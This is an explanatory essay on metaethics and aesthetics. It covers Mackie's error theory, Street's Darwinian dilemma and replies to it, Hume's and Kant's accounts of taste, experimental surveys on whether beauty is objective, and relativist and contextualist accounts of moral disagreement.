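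Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, gives the standard reconstruction of Mackie's argument. By definition, a moral obligation would be objectively prescriptive, which means roughly that it would direct our conduct with an authority independent of our wishes and agreements. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive, so there are no moral obligations. The same reasoning applies to moral goodness, rightness and other moral properties.

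To show how strange an objective value would be, Mackie pointed to Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who came to know the Form would thereby know what to pursue and be moved to pursue it, whatever they had wanted before. Nothing that scientists study works like this. Mackie added that we would need a special faculty to detect such a thing, unlike our ways of knowing anything else. He also explained why people might believe in objective values even if there were none. People who are disgusted by a fungus tend to think of foulness as a quality of the fungus. Similarly, Mackie thought, we treat our attitudes to cruelty as if they were perceptions of something in the cruel act. We have a motive to do so, because a society needs its rules to have authority.

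The strangeness of moral facts is a weak objection on its own, since curved spacetime is strange too. But physicists accept curved spacetime because it explains what they observe, and non-naturalists admit that moral facts explain no observations. Mackie's argument is therefore strongest against the realists who have conceded most to Harman, unless they have another kind of justification for believing in moral facts, such as Enoch's.

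The force of Mackie's argument depends on what "prescriptive" means. If it means that moral facts would have to motivate anyone who recognised them, a realist can deny that they do, since people often admit that something is wrong and do it without reluctance. The argument is a threat to realists if "prescriptive" means that moral facts would have to give everyone a reason to act, whether or not they were moved by it, because many realists believe this. Railton avoids the argument by denying that morality includes any such claim. John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher, denies that a value has to be independent of human responses to be real. The surveys of ordinary speakers also cast some doubt on Mackie's premise about what moral statements mean.

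Error theorists think claims about what is morally permitted are untrue too, so they do not conclude that torture is permitted. They disagree about what to do with morality. Some would stop making moral claims. The philosopher Richard Joyce would keep morality as a useful fiction, which can influence people in the way a novel can affect a reader who knows its events never happened. Others think people are better off continuing to believe in morality, even though it is false.

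### Was Mackie an error theorist?

Mackie invented the term "error theory", but Berker argues that he did not hold the view philosophers now call by that name. Berker counts forty-six places where Mackie states his main thesis as the claim that there are no *objective* values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. Mackie also called himself a subjectivist, and he spent the second half of his book defending a theory of how we should act. On the standard reading, that is very odd. Harman joked that it was like proving that God does not exist and then discussing whether He is wise and loving. In Berker's view, Mackie thought that moral values exist but are made by people, who are mistaken only in assuming that these values are objective. In *The Miracle of Theism*, which he finished shortly before his death in 1981, Mackie described his account as a reply to nihilism about value.

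Mackie also called his view moral scepticism, and he wrote that one way of stating it is that value statements cannot be true or false, though he immediately warned that this could mislead. Berker grants that the passage counts somewhat against his reading. Berker must also assume that Mackie thought a claim could be true even if its meaning included a false assumption.

The history of science has a parallel for each reading. Chemists once thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and they stopped believing in it when they found that nothing fitted the description. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but when physicists learned to split atoms, they kept believing in atoms and gave up the idea that they were indivisible. The dispute about Mackie is over whether he thought objectivity was as essential to moral value as its supposed chemical role was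 to phlogiston. Philosophers who think that objectivity is essential to moral value, and that nothing is objectively prescriptive, are error theorists in the sense used here, whether or not Mackie was one.

### Companions in guilt

Mackie expected his opponents to look for "companions in guilt", meaning other widely accepted things that his argument would also rule out. Numbers are one candidate. Philosophers now more often discuss reasons for belief, and Terence Cuneo in particular has developed this version of the argument.

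A smoker might be happier believing that smoking is harmless, but the medical evidence gives him a reason to believe otherwise, and this reason does not seem to depend on what he wants. If so, there is at least one fact that is independent of his wishes and bears on what he should think. If Mackie is right that no such fact can exist, there are no reasons to believe anything, including his own view. An error theory about all reasons seems much harder to accept than one about morality.

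One reply is that the evidence merely makes it likely that smoking is harmful, which is an ordinary fact about statistics and biology. The smoker has a reason to believe what is likely only if he wants true beliefs, just as the climber's reason to check her rope depended on what she wanted. But a smoker who admits that the evidence is overwhelming and shrugs it off still seems irrational, not just unusual in his priorities. Whether people find the reply convincing tends to depend on whether they think any question remains about what to believe once they accept that something is almost certainly true.

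Error theorists can also accept that there are no reasons for belief. They can consistently hold that an error theory about all reasons is true, and even that the evidence makes it likely, while denying that anybody ought to believe it. Realists answer that we are surer that evidence gives us reasons than we are of any premise in Mackie's argument. That may well be so, but the reply shows only that something is wrong with the argument. It doesn't identify the mistake or explain what a reason is. Someone who is very confident of Mackie's premises can instead conclude that there are no reasons for belief.

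### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Mackie's question about how anyone could detect objective values became more pressing when philosophers considered where our values come from. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. We would expect these judgements if ancestors who were inclined to make them left more descendants.

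Street argues that natural selection shaped our moral views indirectly. It acted on basic tendencies, such as an animal's feeling that a threat to its offspring demands a response, and culture and reflection then built on them. Had we evolved like lions, with males who felt called on to kill cubs fathered by rivals and females who did not hold it against them, our considered moral views would probably have been very different. Street stresses that the details are speculative and that her argument depends on this picture being roughly right.

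Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the stance-independent truths they believe in. They could say there is no relation. Evolution would then have acted on our values as wind and tides act on an unsteered boat. The boat could reach its destination only by luck, and likewise our values are probably mostly wrong. A realist may answer that we can correct our values by reasoning about them. But we can assess one value only by relying on others, and Street argues that if evolution distorted them all, our reasoning about them is distorted too.

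The other option is to say that evolution led us towards moral truth. Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a rival hypothesis is better, on which valuing our children was useful because it made us look after them. The rival is simpler because it does not involve moral truth. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, but irreducible moral truths cannot physically harm anyone, so it is a mystery how grasping them would help. The rival also explains more, including tendencies many of us now reject, such as the readiness to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. Hardly any realist would say we evolved this tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

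Street thinks the dilemma also applies to naturalists, even though natural facts can affect survival. We still need to know which natural facts are the moral ones, and evolution shaped our judgements about that too. If a naturalist view makes the answer depend on our attitudes, Street does not count it as realist. She puts Railton's account of a person's good in this class, because on his account a big enough change in what someone would want with full information would change what is good for that person. Street thinks anti-realists avoid the dilemma. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, whatever shaped the attitudes also helped to shape the truth, so it is no coincidence that the two match.

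### Does the third-factor reply beg the question?

Street says that realists who accept any relation must claim that evolution tracked the truth. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes up what he considers the strongest form of the challenge, which is to explain why our normative beliefs so often match the normative truths. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out his answer step by step. Two things may be correlated because one causes or constitutes the other, but robust realists can't say either of moral truths and moral beliefs. A third factor may instead be responsible for both, as falling air pressure causes both a dropping barometer and the storm that follows.

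Enoch's third factor is survival. He assumes that survival, or whatever natural selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave us a tendency to value what helps us survive, so we tend to value things that are good, even though their goodness had no effect on us. Our starting point is then close enough to the truth for reflection to correct many of the remaining mistakes. Enoch admits that some luck remains, because it is fortunate that natural selection favours something good. He thinks this one modest piece of luck is much easier to accept than a separate coincidence for each true belief.

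Other realists have proposed different factors. Erik Wielenberg suggests that having certain mental capacities gives a creature rights. A creature needs those same capacities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct.

These replies all rely on a moral premise, such as that survival is good, and Street questions our confidence in exactly such premises. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* reports that many philosophers therefore dismiss the replies as circular, but adds that circularity may be hard to avoid altogether. We cannot show that our eyesight is reliable without eventually trusting our senses, or justify learning from experience without drawing on experience. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common companions-in-guilt response to Street. Evolution also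 shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence, so her argument would equally undermine realism about reasons for belief.

Street argues that a match between evolved values and moral truth would be wildly improbable, and she means this as a warning that our moral judgment is probably unreliable. Her warning is like a doctor telling a woman that a drug has probably impaired her arithmetic, in which case she cannot reassure herself by checking her sums in her head. If someone pointed out only that she had never verified her arithmetic except by using arithmetic, she would have no reason to stop trusting it. But Street's estimate treats almost any set of values as equally likely to be the true one. A realist who thinks it obvious that agony is bad will not start from that assumption, and it is hard to see how we could calculate the odds while assuming nothing about morality.

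Street's lions provide a better objection to the third-factor reply. Suppose that they could do philosophy and believed that killing a rival's cubs is good. They could reason that selection favoured cub-killing, that cub-killing is good, and that their moral beliefs are therefore roughly reliable. This argument would have the same form as Enoch's and persuade them just as well. A test that creatures with opposite values could all pass gives little independent support to any of those values. The test still has some value, since our own values have led many of us to condemn our hostility to outsiders, and a lion philosopher might find similar conflicts. So the reply can show a realist who already trusts her basic moral judgements that she may go on doing so while accepting Darwin, but it doesn't help someone who has suspended all of those judgements and wants a reason to trust them again.

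### Moral knowledge and what to do

In his 2025 book *Good as Usual*, Timothy Williamson defends realism against another of Street's arguments. Street described a case much like Moral Twin Earth and claimed that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes could show which of the two properties "good" should pick out. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths, and that one of the two properties may be more natural, in the way that being gold is more natural than being either gold or a Tuesday.

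Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees that this makes realism easy to defend but argues that the defense gains little, because it leaves open what to do. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community has a similar word, "ought-twin", and we also know that we ought-twin not to kill the one. We know all the facts about both properties, yet we still have to decide which to follow. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, since we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. Naturalness does not settle the matter either. If one community's word for "tasty" picked out a chemically more natural property than another's, nobody would conclude that its members had better taste in food.

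The obvious realist response is that someone who knows she ought to do something has nothing left to decide, and is confused or weak-willed if she still asks whether to do it. Clarke-Doane asks what it means to say that the knowledge settles the question. If this is a further fact about knowledge and action, there will be a twin version of that fact too. If it expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment settles the question, not the fact. A realist might reject both options and insist that "what to do" has no meaning apart from "what I ought to do". If the realist is wrong, a person could know every non-natural moral fact and still lack the guidance that led realists to prefer such facts to Railton's.

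## Comparing moral judgement with judgements about art

People who think morality is subjective usually compare it to art rather than to gravity or mathematics, assuming that one opinion about a painting is as good as another. Philosophers have questioned that assumption since at least the eighteenth century, and today they are evenly split over whether aesthetic value is objective. If the assumption is false, people could be wrong about moral questions even if morality resembles art.

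### Hume's good critics

"There is no disputing about tastes" was already a proverb when the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed it in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume first gives the argument for it. An opinion is about something outside itself, so if a thousand people hold different opinions about the same thing, at most one of them is right. A feeling is not, so a thousand people's different feelings about a poem can all be real without any of them misdescribing it. If beauty is a matter of feeling, then nobody can be mistaken about it.

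Hume points out that common sense also rejects the proverb. John Ogilby was a minor poet and translator, and anyone who called him John Milton's equal would sound as absurd as someone who said that a molehill was as high as the mountain on Tenerife. We accept that all tastes are equal only when the works are close in merit. Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison. Bunyan's reputation has since overtaken Addison's, so a ranking that seems obvious to a whole literary culture may not last.

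Hume still has to explain how one feeling can be better than another. He argues that human minds are built alike, so certain qualities tend to please everyone, but many things can interfere, just as a man with a fever does not trust his palate. To show what a good palate can do, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says the same but for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

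A good critic, according to Hume, has five marks:

- delicacy, which is the ability to notice small qualities, as Sancho's relatives did
- practice in the particular art
- experience of comparing many works, without which even a crude painting can seem wonderful
- freedom from prejudice, including prejudice against the customs of another age
- good sense, which a critic needs in order to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose

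The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. On this view, beauty depends on human responses, but not on those of just any observer. Ideal observer theories of morality treat rightness in much the same way.

The usual objection is that this is circular. If good books are the ones good critics like, and good critics are the people who like good books, we have learned nothing about either. Hume replied that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact. We can check whether a taster detects leather without first deciding whether the wine is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* credits the philosopher Peter Kivy with the point that this escapes the circle but starts a regress, because somebody has to judge whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. The regress is less worrying for delicacy and practice, which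 we can test, than for prejudice. We may already need a view of a war poem before we can say that a critic's dislike of it is prejudice and not insight. The same difficulty arises in deciding who is a good judge of cruelty.

Hume's other test is whether a work keeps pleasing people over time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, who had no reason to flatter or envy him. This is good evidence that his poems appeal to something widely shared, though schools and copyists also influence which works survive.

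Hume's standard of taste does not settle every difference in preference. He says that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences is a mistake. He thinks it pointless to look for a rule that would decide between them.

### Kant's demand for agreement

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Immanuel Kant contrasts two things we might say about a rose. Someone who says that it smells pleasant speaks only for herself, and can accept that the same scent gives another person a headache. Someone who says that it is beautiful claims to speak "with a universal voice". She thinks that everyone ought to agree with her, even though she knows from experience that people often don't.

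Kant has to explain how she can demand this when her judgement rests only on her own pleasure. He first rules out two sources of the pleasure. If it came from bodily sensation, it would be as private as the enjoyment of a smell. If it came from applying a concept, there would be a rule for beauty, and she could prove that the rose met it. He concludes that it comes from the activity of the mind in perceiving the rose. Imagination gathers what the senses provide, and understanding unifies it. Normally a concept directs them, as when we identify a plant, but when we find something beautiful they work in harmony without one, which Kant calls "free play". Everyone must have both faculties and be able to bring them into accord, or they could not know anything. The pleasure therefore comes from something everyone shares, so each of us may expect it of others.

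The last step of Kant's argument is the weakest, because the fact that people share imagination and understanding does not show that the same objects set those faculties in play. Almost everyone has a sense of humour, but the same jokes do not amuse us all. The argument may also prove too much. If all knowledge requires imagination and understanding to be in accord, it is hard to see why everything we recognise isn't beautiful. Kant can answer that beauty involves an especially lively accord, but people might differ over which things produce it.

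In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), Nick Zangwill suggests that Kant may have described the problem correctly even if his solution fails. Zangwill divides judgements into three kinds.

| Kind of judgement | Example | Does it rest on a felt response? | Does it claim to be correct for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | "The tower is round" | No | Yes |
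| Taste | "The sonnet is beautiful" | Yes | Yes |
| Niceness | "Canary wine is nice" | Yes | No |

A judgement has intersubjective validity if it is correct or incorrect no matter who makes it. Zangwill accepts that there are experts on food, but says they know only what most people enjoy. It makes sense to say that most people are wrong about a symphony, but not that they are wrong about whether salted butter is nice.

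"Morality is like art" could mean two things. If moral judgements are like judgements that something is nice, a defender of slavery just has different preferences from ours. If they are like judgements of taste as Hume and Kant understood them, they rest on feeling, but the defender of slavery is still wrong, perhaps because prejudice has distorted his response. Hume based both morality and beauty on feeling but did not think that all feelings were equally good.

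### What people say about beauty

Hume, Kant and Zangwill all appeal to how people ordinarily think about beauty. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, tested whether they were right. They asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said one of them must be correct and the other not, while 41 per cent said both were correct and 52 per cent said it made no sense to talk about correctness.

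The least popular answer in every region was that one party must be correct. The share who chose it ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia, where the participants were students in India and Indonesia. People disagreed more about the other answers. In East Asia 54 per cent said both were correct, while in South America 69 per cent said correctness did not apply.

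The study followed smaller ones in which Cova and Nicolas Pain questioned 80 students in the Latin Quarter of Paris. Of the 20 who chose their own example of something beautiful, two said that one side in a disagreement about its beauty must be right. Critics suggested that Parisian students were repeating a fashionable relativism, but the international results make that explanation unlikely.

Another worry was that the wording affected the answers, since "I find this beautiful" and "I don't" can both be true as reports of the speakers' reactions. Cova and colleagues therefore gave 214 Americans one of two stories. In one, two people disagree about whether a distant tower is round, and 70 per cent of participants said that only one of them was correct. In the other, two people disagree about whether they find a painting beautiful, and 13 per cent said that only one was correct. This figure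 rose to 23 per cent when a further group read a version in which the speaker says, "This painting is beautiful". The original wording had exaggerated the result, but even with the new wording most participants did not say that only one person was correct.

Zangwill objected that people may think there is a right answer about beauty and still refuse to call anyone "right", because neither speaker can justify the claim. Cova, in *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, reports testing this by asking about several disagreements and including the answer that a single truth exists but neither person can be called right, since neither has any way of knowing it. This answer was chosen by 46 per cent for a dispute over whether Caesar ate soup on his twenty-first birthday, and by 3 per cent for a dispute over the beauty of the *Mona Lisa*. So people do sometimes withhold the word "right" for the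 reason Zangwill gave, but this does not explain their answers about art.

James Andow found a more serious problem with the method. Fewer people rejected an objective answer about beauty when they weren't limited to choosing one answer from a list. In *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (2021), he told 142 people about two strangers from different cultures who disagree about whether an object is beautiful. When participants had to choose one answer from a list like Cova's, all but one rejected the idea that only one stranger was right. He also let the same people comment on other aspects of the case, such as whether the strangers meant the same thing by "beauty", and then rate the statement that the object really is beautiful or not, whatever anyone thinks. This time 69 per cent disagreed, 17 per cent agreed and the rest were neutral.

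In a later study, Andow described John, whose taste in cars is predictable, looking at a car in perfect conditions and judging it beautiful. Eighty-two per cent of those asked said that John could be wrong, which is surprising if people think that correctness does not apply to beauty. But 84 per cent said that he could also be wrong about whether the car was pleasing. People seem to allow for some kind of mistake even about what they enjoy, so saying that John could be wrong about beauty does not show that they share Kant's view of it. Andow suggests that they may think a judgement is correct relative to something narrower than a person, such as a person at a certain time and place.

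### What people do about beauty

Contesi, Terrone and colleagues argue in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* that these surveys don't resolve the puzzle about taste. Philosophers already accepted that people say taste is subjective, and were puzzled because the same people argue about films, trust critics and scoff at absurd rankings. Similarly, many employers sincerely reject racism yet pass over applicants whose names sound black, so what they say doesn't show that they are free of prejudice. On this view, Cova's results confirm what people say about taste but don't address the behaviour that conflicts with it.

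The objection is fair, but behaviour is hard to interpret too. Cova reviews several attempts to find hidden objectivism in what people do. People distinguish good taste from bad in art, but they also do so for food and wine. In a study by Dylan Murray, most participants said that they disagreed with someone who found a thing beautiful but did not think that person was incorrect. People who felt bad about enjoying a trashy book or film worried more about what it revealed about them than about the quality of the work. Someone arguing about a film may be trying to get a friend to see it in a certain way, or to show that their own reaction is reasonable, and neither aim requires a fact about whether the film is good.

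Research has firmly established that most people call beauty subjective when asked, but it is unsettled whether they treat it that way. The same gap between what people say and what they do affects surveys about morality. Even so, when researchers ask the same questions about morality and taste, participants consistently rate moral claims as more objective. Goodwin and Darley found this among students, and Cova reports the same result in China, Poland and Ecuador. Most people therefore do not appear to regard morality as a kind of taste, whether or not they consider taste subjective.

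### Taking someone's word for it

Someone who has never seen a painting can learn from a catalogue that it is two metres wide, but it seems odd for her to say, based only on the catalogue, that it is beautiful. In experiments that Cova describes, Andow asked whether someone could legitimately form a belief about a painting on the word of a friend or an expert. Most participants said no when the belief was that the painting was beautiful or ugly, even if the source was an expert.

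Kant held that other people's agreement can give us reason to correct a judgement about what we see, but cannot show us that something is beautiful. A man who sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town will begin to doubt his eyes, and may reasonably accept that the others are right. If a hundred people praise a poem that leaves him cold, he may wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but he has to feel the poem's beauty for himself. Kant also gives the example of a young poet who ignores the opinions of the public and his friends, and changes his mind about his early work only once practice has sharpened his judgement.

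Morality seems at first to be like this. Suppose a woman gives up meat only because a friend told her that eating it was wrong. If asked for a reason, she can only name her friend. She will not know what to do about eggs or leather, and she seems not to have made the view her own. Kant thought that people must find the rule of conduct in themselves, because they remain responsible for their actions and cannot shift the blame to a teacher.

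This does not show that moral judgements are only expressions of taste. Arithmetic is objective, yet a pupil who copies the answer to a sum may know the answer without understanding why it is right, and she would need that understanding to solve the next one. The woman who gave up meat may be in the same position.

Andow's studies suggest several reasons why people distrust reports of beauty. People who thought that others rarely disagreed about art or lied about liking it tended to treat reports about beauty much like other reports. In a later study, doubts about whether beauty has a right answer also helped explain the distrust. Some of the distrust is therefore ordinary caution about unreliable witnesses, which would make sense even if beauty were objective.

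We can also be obliged to act on moral advice, but not on a review. If an experienced nurse tells a new colleague that his way of joking with dying patients is cruel, he ought to stop at once and work out the reason later. If he ignored her because he had not yet seen the cruelty for himself, he would risk hurting his patients, whereas someone who ignores a critic risks only a dull evening. Kant's rule for poems is therefore a bad rule for conduct. We can explain why the colleague should listen without supposing that moral facts exist, since the nurse may simply know more about what upsets patients.

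### Whether reasons can compel agreement

Kant compared a critic who tries to prove that a play is good to a cook who lists the ingredients of a dish. Even if the diner likes every ingredient, he will still judge the dish by tasting it. If a play bored Kant without breaking any of the critics' rules, he would sooner think the rules were wrong than change his judgement. Hume, who was more hopeful about argument, thought we could silence a bad critic by showing that a principle he already accepts in other cases applies to this one. This shows that the critic has missed something, but it does not make him enjoy the poem.

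Reasoning from one case to another is more compelling in ethics than in art. If we know that it was wrong for a salesman to deceive a confused old man to get his savings, we have a very good reason to think it is wrong when another salesman does the same. Someone who condemns only one of them has to point to a relevant difference. But if a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful sonnet, that gives us no reason to expect it to be beautiful, and a reader who loves one sonnet and is bored by another doesn't have to justify himself in this way. Kant drew a similar distinction, holding that judgements about what is good rest on concepts, while judgements of beauty do not.

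Still, consistency alone cannot make a person decent. A slaveholder who admits that his own children's suffering matters can avoid inconsistency by insisting that race is a relevant difference, or by caring less about his children. Mathematical proofs have the same limit, because they bind only people who accept the axioms. Some philosophers, called particularists, think moral reasons work much more like reasons in art, so a feature that makes one act wrong might count in favour of another.

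Agreement on moral principles can also be shallower than it looks. Hume observed that everyone praises justice and prudence because the words imply praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admired prudence, but Homer's Ulysses lies even when he gains nothing by it, while Fénelon's hero, the son of Ulysses, would rather risk his life than lie. Hume thought this gave some support to the view that morality comes from feeling, since shared words also hide disagreements about taste.

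### What a mistake costs other people

Someone who fails to appreciate Milton mostly deprives himself, while someone who fails to see that slavery is wrong may harm others by owning slaves. Bad taste can also harm others, as when a council demolishes a fine building that people loved, but we usually describe that as a wrong done to those people, and so as a moral mistake as well.

Disagreement is easier to tolerate in art partly because people can often follow their own tastes without affecting anyone else. Two friends who disagree about Ovid can read different books, but two people who disagree about whether a landlord may evict a sick tenant cannot both get their way, and the tenant has more at stake than either of them. Hume regarded some differences in taste as blameless, including those that come with age, but moral differences are harder to excuse in this way. We would not blame an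 older man for preferring Tacitus, but if age also made him indifferent to other people's pain, we would not treat that as merely a matter of temperament.

Hume does not extend to morals the tolerance he recommends in art. He thinks a sensible reader should overlook an ancient poet's theology and not mind princesses fetching water from the spring. But if a poet describes cruelty without any sign of disapproval, Hume considers the poem worse for it, and he refuses to share the poet's feelings even while reading. He adds that changing our moral feelings takes a "very violent effort", whereas we can enter into almost any outdated theory with a little imagination.

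High stakes do not make a judgement objective, however. Driving on the left in Paris could kill someone, but the rule against it is a convention that the French could change. People need to live together, so they would have a motive to demand agreement about theft and violence whatever morality is, even if it consists entirely of feelings.

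## Whether two people who disagree can both be right

Hume thought that one reader could prefer Ovid and another Tacitus without either making a mistake. If moral disagreements were like that, it would be unsurprising that so many never end. Some philosophers go further and treat persistent disagreement as evidence that there is no objective moral truth.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie's other main argument against objective values starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, periods and classes. He accepted that disagreement alone doesn't rule out objective values, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they have to speculate beyond inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because ways of life do. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found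 this explanation more plausible than the idea that moral codes are perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a case that fits his account. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the higher rates of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South than in the North to a code of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. They traced the code to settlers whose ancestors herded animals in places such as Scotland, where a herder known for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. This explains the code without supposing that anyone perceived a moral truth about insults.

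Mackie's account supports Harman's claim that we can explain moral beliefs without moral facts, but it does not show that there are no moral facts. People might approve of monogamy only because they grew up with it, and monogamy might still be right. To conclude from disagreement that there are no moral facts, an anti-realist needs a further premise, such as that people would agree about any moral facts in favourable conditions. Most realists accept something like this, since moral facts that nobody could discover would be of little use, but they usually reply that conditions have not been favourable.

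### What else could explain the disagreement

Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about non-moral questions. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of cultures that treat their dead differently because they believe different things about what happens after death. He doubts that all moral disagreement is like this, since teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make him support human rights.

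Self-interest explains more of the disagreement. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, most well-off people live very immorally, which would explain why hardly anyone believes them. Enoch also notes that it would be surprising if the American South had condemned slavery and the North had defended it. Mathematicians usually have little at stake in whether a conjecture is true, which may be why they argue less. People also dispute factual questions that affect their interests, such as what causes global warming, and few conclude from this that the questions have no correct answer.

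Realists can explain some moral disagreement by saying that self-interest biases people's judgement. This is a good defence of realism, but it isn't evidence for it, because we would also expect moral views to suit the people who hold them if those views merely reflected ways of life. Self-interest also poorly explains disputes in which neither side has anything to gain, such as philosophers' disagreements about whether to kill one stranger to save five. Parfit thought it too early to draw anti-realist conclusions from such disputes, because people have worked on moral philosophy free of religious constraints for only a short time. That is a reason for patience, but it doesn't show that agreement will come.

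### Whether the argument defeats itself

Philosophers disagree about metaethics as stubbornly as people disagree about morality. Enoch points out that if such disagreement showed that a subject had no objective truths, metaethics would have none either. There would then be no objective truth about whether disagreement undermines objectivity, so the argument from disagreement would defeat itself.

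This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that there is no fact of the matter simply because intelligent people can't agree. It is less serious for Mackie, who explained moral disagreement by people's different ways of life. To turn his argument against him, a realist would have to show that ways of life also produce people's metaethical opinions. They may do so to some extent, since Goodwin and Darley found that participants who based morality on God were more objectivist. But ways of life explain less convincingly why two professors with similar lives disagree about expressivism. Enoch himself allows that someone might find a relevant difference between moral and metaethical disagreement, though he doesn't expect it to be easy.

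A relativist could also accept that metaethical truth is relative, but would then have few arguments to offer people whose metaethical standards favour realism. A self-defeating argument can still have a true conclusion, so Enoch's point removes one reason to reject moral realism without providing a reason to accept it.

### Ann and Ben on liquorice

Suppose Ann and Ben have both eaten plenty of liquorice. Ann says "Liquorice is tasty" and Ben says "No, it isn't". Most people would say that they disagree and that neither is wrong, but it is hard to find a theory of what their words mean that allows them to disagree without either being wrong.

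According to contextualists, a sentence like Ann's expresses a different claim depending on who says it, as "I am cold" does. Ann is claiming that liquorice tastes good to her, and Ben is denying that it tastes good to him. Both are right, but they do not contradict each other, any more than they would if Ann said "My name is Ann" and Ben said "My name is not Ann". Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement. MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Relativism and Disagreement* that "No, it isn't" would be a very odd reply if Ann had said only that liquorice tasted good to her.

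A contextualist can reply that Ann and Ben are talking about a standard of taste that they treat as shared for the conversation, so they do contradict each other, and each may be trying to persuade the other. MacFarlane objects that people also disagree outside conversations. At ten he called fish sticks delicious, and he now denies it. He seems to disagree with his younger self, though the two can't talk. Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010), in *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, answer that relativists attack a crude form of contextualism. They also think people's sense of disagreeing about taste comes and goes with a naive realism about it. If so, Ann may feel that Ben has contradicted her only while she thinks of tastiness as a quality of the liquorice itself.

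On MacFarlane's theory, Ann and Ben dispute a single claim, and its truth depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it. Each is right when judged by their own taste and wrong when judged by the other's. A friend who hears them argue will judge them both by her own taste.

The theory has to refer to the assessor, not just the speaker. Suppose "Joe is sitting" is a single claim that can be true at two o'clock and false at three. If you accept it at two and I reject it at three, we can both be right, but we haven't disagreed. The same would happen if we judged Ann's remark that liquorice is tasty by Ann's taste and Ben's denial by Ben's. MacFarlane therefore has each assessor judge both remarks by the assessor's own taste. Liquorice can't be both tasty and not tasty by the same taste, so the disagreement is real, but nobody who assesses it can say that both are right.

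MacFarlane suggests that we talk this way because arguments are uncomfortable, which pushes people towards sharing tastes and senses of humour. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises a difficulty for this sort of theory. Learning that a careful person disagrees with you is sometimes a reason to change your mind, but the disagreements relativists describe never provide one. That seems acceptable when the question is whether liquorice tastes good, but it is harder to accept when the question is whether to end a patient's life, where most people think they should take a thoughtful colleague's objection seriously.

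### Faultless disagreement

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people believe such cases exist, but a short argument seems to rule them out. Suppose Ann believes liquorice is tasty and Ben believes it isn't. If it is tasty, Ben's belief is untrue, and if it isn't, Ann's is. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

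Kölbel avoids this conclusion by changing the last step. On his view, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from your own perspective, and people can have different perspectives on taste. He thinks we learn which subjects allow different perspectives as we learn to talk. A teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a child call it delicious, but will correct a child who miscounts the chairs in the room.

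MacFarlane's example of Joe suggests a problem with this. If we judge Ann and Ben each from their own perspective, it is unclear whether they still disagree, and if we judge both from the same perspective, one of them is mistaken. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that neither of the two main alternatives to contextualism solves the problem of disagreement, though both were supposed to.

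Realists can accept a weaker kind of faultlessness. Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, distinguishes a fault in how someone reached a belief from the fault of believing something false. Two historians with the same incomplete records may reach opposite conclusions about who started a fire without either reasoning badly, though one of them is wrong. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that a moral realist can treat some moral disagreements this way. Kölbel objects that a flawless thinker with all the relevant evidence would not end up with a false belief. This objection is weaker in cases like the historians', where the evidence is incomplete.

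### Whether eating meat is wrong

Suppose Ann now says "Eating meat is wrong" and Ben denies it.

| Account | What Ann is claiming | Does Ben contradict her? | Is one of them mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Eating meat is wrong, whatever anyone thinks | Yes | Yes |
| Contextualism | Eating meat is wrong by Ann's standards | No, unless they share standards | Not necessarily |
| MacFarlane's relativism | Eating meat is wrong, which is true or false by the standards of whoever assesses it | Yes | Yes, by any one assessor's standards |
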